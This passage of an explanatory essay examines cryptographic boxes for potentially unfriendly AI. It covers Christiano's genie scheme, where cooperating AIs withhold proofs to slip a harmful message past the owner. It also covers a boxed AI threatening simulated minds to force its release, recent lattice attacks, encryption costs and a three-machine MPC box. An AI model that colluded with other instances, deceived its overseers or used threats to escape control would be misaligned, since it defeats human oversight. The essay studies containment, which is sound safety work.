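Christiano argued that honesty is best for each genie whatever the others do, since a genie that withholds a proof suffers the worst possible fate and no later genie can make up for it. He later added a note to the post comparing this to the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gives you a thousand dollars more, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer. Christiano did not accept that a rational AI would always take both boxes, so he could not use the same logic to show that a rational genie would be honest.

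The genies are similar enough that each can predict how the others will reason. They can therefore arrive at the same plan without communicating, by each asking which policy would be best if all of them followed it. A commenter suggested that they might all aim for the first valid proof that contains a harmful message. Suppose this proof is 110 in the three-bit example. The genie asked for a proof beginning with 0 withholds 011, and the genie asked for one beginning with 10 withholds 101. The owner destroys both genies and ends up reading 110.

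The shortcut has the same weakness. Suppose there are about a million valid proofs, so the owner should end up with 20 constraints. His search will probably include questions about 16, 12 and 10 constraints. If the genies that get those questions withhold their proofs, he will conclude that nine is the maximum. Nine constraints leave about 2,000 valid proofs, and the last genie can send the worst of them. Genies that control only one bit each can therefore work together to regain the free choice that the scheme was meant to remove.

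Whether such a sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what the genies want. One commenter imagined genies that want paperclips, staples and buckets using a poisoned proof to bring about an AI that makes some of each. A genie might value a small share of the universe more than its release. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme, but thought it would not tempt an AI that cares only about which button someone presses first. He later admitted that he could not prove that even this AI would be honest. It might suspect that it was in a simulation, and that someone would press the real reward button only if the simulated AI gave up its own reward.

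In April 2012, a commenter asked Christiano to reconsider in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a puzzle by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor. An AI that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, a powerful being has given this AI a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants only staples would have received a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before they knew the digit, both AIs would have agreed to exchange universes, since each would have swapped a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ of the items it wants for a 50% chance of 10²⁰. It is unclear whether the paperclip AI should honour that agreement once it knows the digit, and commenters on the puzzle did not settle the question.

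A genie is in a similar position before it starts looking for a proof. It does not yet know whether it will find one, which could win its release, or fail and face destruction whatever it does. It might therefore commit to cooperating with the other genies, and keep that commitment even after finding a proof.

Christiano replied that he had learned much since writing the post and that the genie scheme does not work, though "the preceding article about boxing held up surprisingly well." Both can be true because the encryption contains Hal whatever it wants, while the genie scheme depends on what every genie wants. Since the genie scheme fails, operators who run many similar AIs should add up all the bits they decrypt, as if a single AI had chosen them.

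### Influence without a message

A boxed AI might also influence people without sending any output. The commenter who imagined humanlike minds inside the box added that Hal could torture them until the operators released it, and asked why running Hal in a box was better than not running it at all.

Hal has a reason to hurt these minds only if it expects the operators to give in. It cannot show them what it is doing, so carrying out the threat would not make them more likely to believe it. If the operators have firmly decided never to release Hal, and Hal can infer this from its data, it has no reason to make the threat. This protection depends on the operators' character, which cryptography cannot guarantee.

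Someone suggested hiring sociopaths as guards. The reply was that Hal would find something else to tempt them with, such as beautiful music or a way to get rich that really works. But Hal could not offer them a sample without getting it past the output check, so only their own guesses about what it might provide could tempt them.

The AI's welfare is a problem even if the AI is no threat to anyone. If an AI can suffer, the box would hide its suffering from people who would want to stop it, and a cruel owner could use the box for this purpose. An inspector without the secret key could not distinguish a mind in pain from a program that counts. The operators could run a second encrypted check for signs of distress and decrypt the result. But nobody knows how to write such a check, and its result would be one more bit that Hal could try to control.

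## The mathematical assumptions, the cost and a proposed replacement

Nobody has proved that any public-key encryption scheme is secure, and a proof would have to settle the famous open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that an efficient procedure can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions an efficient procedure can check. If you guess the random numbers behind someone's public key, you can check the guess by generating the key again. If P equalled NP, an efficient procedure could find those numbers, and the secret key with them. Secure FHE therefore requires that P differ from NP, but that would not be enough, because encryption also needs random instances of one particular problem to be hard. One of the 2010 commenters put the chance that provably secure homomorphic encryption exists at about 75%, assuming that P differs from NP.

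Christiano's confidence that no AI could outthink him depended on such assumptions. The commenter who expected a superintelligence to break the encryption asked whether learning that "we were wrong about lattices" would be any consolation if the AI then took over the world.

### Attacks on lattices in 2026

In plain LWE, every equation has its own list of random coefficients. Most practical FHE schemes save space with ring-LWE, where a single list of n coefficients supplies n equations, and n is called the degree. Each new equation shifts the list by one place and changes the sign of the number that wraps around. Module-LWE combines several such lists in a k-by-k block, where k is called the rank. This structure makes encryption faster but may help an attacker.

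FHE is also more vulnerable to attack than ordinary encryption. LWE becomes easier as the errors shrink relative to the modulus q, since equations without errors are easy to solve. FHE has to start with relatively small errors because computation makes them grow.

AI systems began finding serious attacks on lattice cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the key strength, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack does not affect FHE, because HAWK depends on the difficulty of finding a rotation that turns one lattice into another, not on LWE. But it supports the commenter's suspicion that experts overlook things.

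The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, which Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, bears more directly on the box. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, applies the same technique to ring-LWE. If N is the size of the encoded problem, the attack takes about 2 to the power of N/√log N steps, with an unknown constant in the exponent. For N = 65,536, the square root is 4, so the exponent is a quarter of N, ignoring the constant. The paper gives no key length at which the attack would beat existing ones, because the constants are so large. The attack is also consistent with the definition of security, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks,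 because it is far slower than polynomial time.

A quantum algorithm that would have broken FHE turned out to be wrong. In August, Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon Web Services whose 1994 algorithm led to Shor's quantum method for factoring, posted a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Shor's method finds a hidden shift among rotations alone, but nobody has found an efficient method that works when reflections are included. Cryptographers know how to turn LWE into a problem of this kind, so Simon's algorithm would have solved plain LWE as well as the structured versions. fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, listed FHE among the schemes that would be broken if the algorithm worked.

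Reviewers found gaps in the proof within days. On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry showed that the algorithm itself could not work, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts. The algorithm collects quantum samples with numerical labels, but uses only about the top third of each label. The three proved that, with so little information, an algorithm of this type can do little better than chance at finding the last bit of the secret. It either gives wrong answers or takes at least about 2 to the power of n/9 steps. Simon posted a revision in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their result.

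A similar scare had occurred in April 2024, when Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for LWE and withdrew it within days. Smart pointed out at the time, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, that FHE relies on LWE. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, recalled that Chen's attack might not have affected basic encryption but would have affected more elaborate schemes. He thought this distinction would not have mattered for long, because other researchers would have improved a working attack.

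On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens ring-LWE and module-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) · log n), which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial for a fixed rank k. The assessment was written by a group of cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results in advance. Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard".

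The attack still requires far too much computation to use. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, an attack at degree 256 would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. But for ML-KEM-512, a key-exchange standard with degree 256 and rank 2, CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The difference comes from the rank and the constants. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack is useful only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1024.

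These assessments cover key exchange and signatures, so their reassuring conclusions do not automatically apply to FHE. ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by raising the rank, which makes the new attack much slower. Ring-based FHE usually keeps the rank at 1 and raises the degree, often into the tens of thousands, and the attack's advantage grows with the degree. This does not break any FHE scheme, but it is a good reason to build the box on plain LWE, even though that requires larger keys and slower computation.

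Plain LWE has held up well this year. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) writes that Anthropic's research does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but CIRG agrees and adds that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for such systems. AI also helped to prove that a related problem, finding a lattice point close to a given target, is NP-hard even if the answer may be almost √n times as far from the target as the closest point. Peikert found this encouraging. The result does not prove that lattice-based encryption is secure, because the encryption relies on problems with larger approximation factors.

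Even a real break would only let someone who ran the attack on Hal's ciphertexts read them, which would not by itself release Hal. The computer's heat or radio noise would depend on what Hal is thinking only if something in the room carried out the attack, and Hal has no obvious way to arrange this because it cannot see its own ciphertexts. The guarantee would no longer hold, but the immediate danger would come from thieves and curious operators. The encryption also does not have to last forever, since an attack discovered in 2040 cannot change a run that ended in 2030, provided nobody kept a copy.

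### What encryption costs

In the 2010 comments, Christiano guessed that each processor operation would take about 300 homomorphic operations. With dedicated hardware, he optimistically expected a program to run "only a couple billion times slower". At that rate, one second of ordinary computing would take about 63 years. He would not have been surprised if researchers who cared about the problem reduced the slowdown to a factor of 100.

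An encrypted program is slow partly because it must compute both sides of every branch and run for the full allotted time. Memory access slows it even more, because hiding which location the program uses requires processing every location at each access. A commenter calculated that 500 megabytes of memory would make a program at least 500 million times slower. Christiano agreed that an ordinary C program would be very slow, but thought that languages such as Lisp were much better suited to encryption. He hoped that more efficient encryption would allow a tenfold slowdown on twenty times as many processors.

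The commenter suggested a neural network instead, because its fixed connections always determine which numbers to combine. Today's AI systems are neural networks. They also suit FHE because they mostly multiply and add long lists of numbers, and some FHE schemes can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and process them all at once.

In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2025) ran BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Without encryption this takes a few milliseconds, so encryption made it roughly 100,000 times slower. The slowdown for a box would be larger, because *THOR* encrypted only the text. A box also has to hide the model's parameters, which makes the multiplications take more computation.

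Encryption would deprive larger models of some of their usual ways of saving computation. Many of them use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but which ones they use depends on the text, so an encrypted model would have to use them all. It would also have to keep generating text up to the maximum length, whereas a language model normally stops when it has finished its answer.

*FHE Can't Save Us* says that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. But in its own example, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, which is a slowdown of several billion. Packing probably explains the difference, because it doesn't speed up a single multiplication but reduces the average time per multiplication when a network does thousands at once.

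The post also estimates that the computation needed grows as λ⁴ · 2ᴸ, where λ is the security parameter and L is the number of operations that must happen one after another. This would rule out any serious AI, since 100 operations in a row would multiply the computation by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The formula makes sense for a scheme without bootstrapping. In the whole-number scheme, each layer of multiplication doubles the length of the noise, so the ciphertexts must be exponentially long to leave room for it. But the post says its estimate includes bootstrapping, which is a mistake. Bootstrapping brings the noise back to a fixed level, so each gate takes about the same amount of computation however many came before it, and the total grows in proportion to the number of gates. People have run BERT under encryption, which they could not have done if the formula were right.

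The post's conclusion holds despite the mistake. The post puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If training costs $100 million, a 1,000-fold slowdown raises the bill to $100 billion, and a 100,000-fold slowdown to $10 trillion. According to the post, specialised chips might eventually reduce the slowdown to between 10-fold and 100-fold, but this would take years, during which unencrypted AI would keep advancing. Running a finished Hal under encryption for a few hours would cost much less but leave the training unprotected.

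The post argues that companies would not pay even a tenfold cost, because they build AI to deploy it and a box restricts deployment. This is only partly convincing, because under the post's own scheme the developers decrypt a model that passes the tests, which then runs at full speed. Competition is the stronger objection, since a company that encrypted its training would finish long after one that did not.

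The last concern raised in the post is that whoever holds the keys and runs the tests would decide whether a superintelligent system is released. Any company with such a system would have this power with or without the box, but encryption would also keep outsiders from seeing what the company was running. The post therefore suggests using secure multi-party computation (MPC) to divide both the computation and the keys among several parties. It estimates that this would make FHE another hundred times slower.

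### Splitting Hal among three machines

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a July 2026 post by Lysandre Terrisse, proposes using MPC without FHE. Terrisse wanted a box that needs no computational assumption, like the one-time pad, which adds a fresh random number to each secret. Someone who sees only the sum learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power.

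Terrisse's first attempt used a quantum version of FHE by Min Liang, which appeared to combine perfect secrecy with a slowdown of at most a factor of three. Terrisse then found a flaw in it, described in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*. A basic quantum operation flips a target bit if a control bit is 1. In Liang's scheme, when this operation left the hidden data unchanged, it also left the ciphertext unchanged. Anyone could therefore apply it, see whether the ciphertext changed, and learn the control bit. Similarly, if a hidden program repeated itself every two steps, so did its ciphertext.

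Terrisse found a partial repair in which one helper holds the key, another holds the ciphertext, and each updates their own part without talking to the other. It works for some quantum operations, but not enough to run every program. For a similar arrangement on ordinary computers, a search through all the functions of two bits found that only those using XOR alone could be computed this way. Running arbitrary programs also requires AND, which becomes possible with three machines.

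Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson discovered the method in the 1980s, and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård discovered it independently in the same decade. To hide a number, the operators draw a random line whose height at 0 is that number, and give each machine the line's height at a different point. Two of these points are enough to work out the line, and so the number, but a single point is compatible with every possible number. The example below hides 3 and 5 and keeps only remainders after division by 17.

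| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 6x | 9 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Sum | 16 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Product | 12 | 16 | 10 | 15 |

To add the hidden numbers, each machine adds its own two shares without sending anything, and the results lie on a new line that starts at 8. Multiplying the shares also gives the right hidden number, but the results lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Multiplying two such results would give a curve that takes five points, and there are only three machines.

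The machines therefore have to communicate to get back to a line. In advance, they jointly create a random number r that none of them knows, and share it twice, once along a parabola and once along a line. To multiply a and b, each machine adds its parabola share of r to its local product and announces the result. The machines can compute ab + r from the three announced values, but this reveals nothing about ab because r is random. Each machine then subtracts its line share of r from ab + r, and the new shares lie on a line that hides ab.

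The machines can run any program if they use a slightly different number system, in which addition acts as XOR and multiplication as AND on bits. Terrisse tested this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can in principle carry out any computation. A large pattern took about one second per step, three times as long as without protection. Terrisse kept all three sets of shares in one program on one computer, so the test measured the extra arithmetic but not the delay of sending messages between separate machines.

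That delay could be large, because the machines have to exchange messages once for each layer of multiplications. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a million layers would add at least 3.3 seconds if the machines were a kilometre apart, and about 12 hours if they were on opposite sides of the Earth. Neural networks help here too, because a machine can add up thousands of local products before the exchange that turns the total back into a line.

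*FHE Can't Save Us* can therefore be right that MPC adds a hundredfold overhead, and Terrisse can be right that MPC is much faster than FHE. In the earlier post, several parties would jointly run a computation that is already under FHE, while Terrisse's machines compute directly on small shares. For MPC on shares, the earlier post gives a formula of between n² and n³ operations per gate for n parties, or between 9 and 27 for three, not counting the network.

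Terrisse's method would remain secure against any quantum computer, and even if P were proved equal to NP. But it replaces the computational assumption with a physical one, that no two machines leak to each other or to the same observer. Leaks from a computer running Hal under FHE reveal nothing, whereas under Terrisse's method someone who picks up the signals of two machines can reconstruct everything. The traffic between the machines must also be secret, and protecting it with ordinary public-key encryption would bring back the computational assumption.

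Encryption that is perfectly secret in theory has failed in this way before. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy used a Bell Telephone machine that encrypted messages with one-time pads. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that whenever the machine encrypted a message, an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory showed spikes that revealed the original text.

Terrisse recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart, perhaps underground and inside metal cages that block radio waves, but concedes that researchers have got signals out of such cages. Adding machines would also help. With five machines and random parabolas instead of lines, any two can leak to each other without revealing anything, and in general the scheme tolerates leaks among any group of fewer than half the machines. But the operators would still have to judge which physical signals could connect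 the machines, a judgement Christiano had hoped to avoid.
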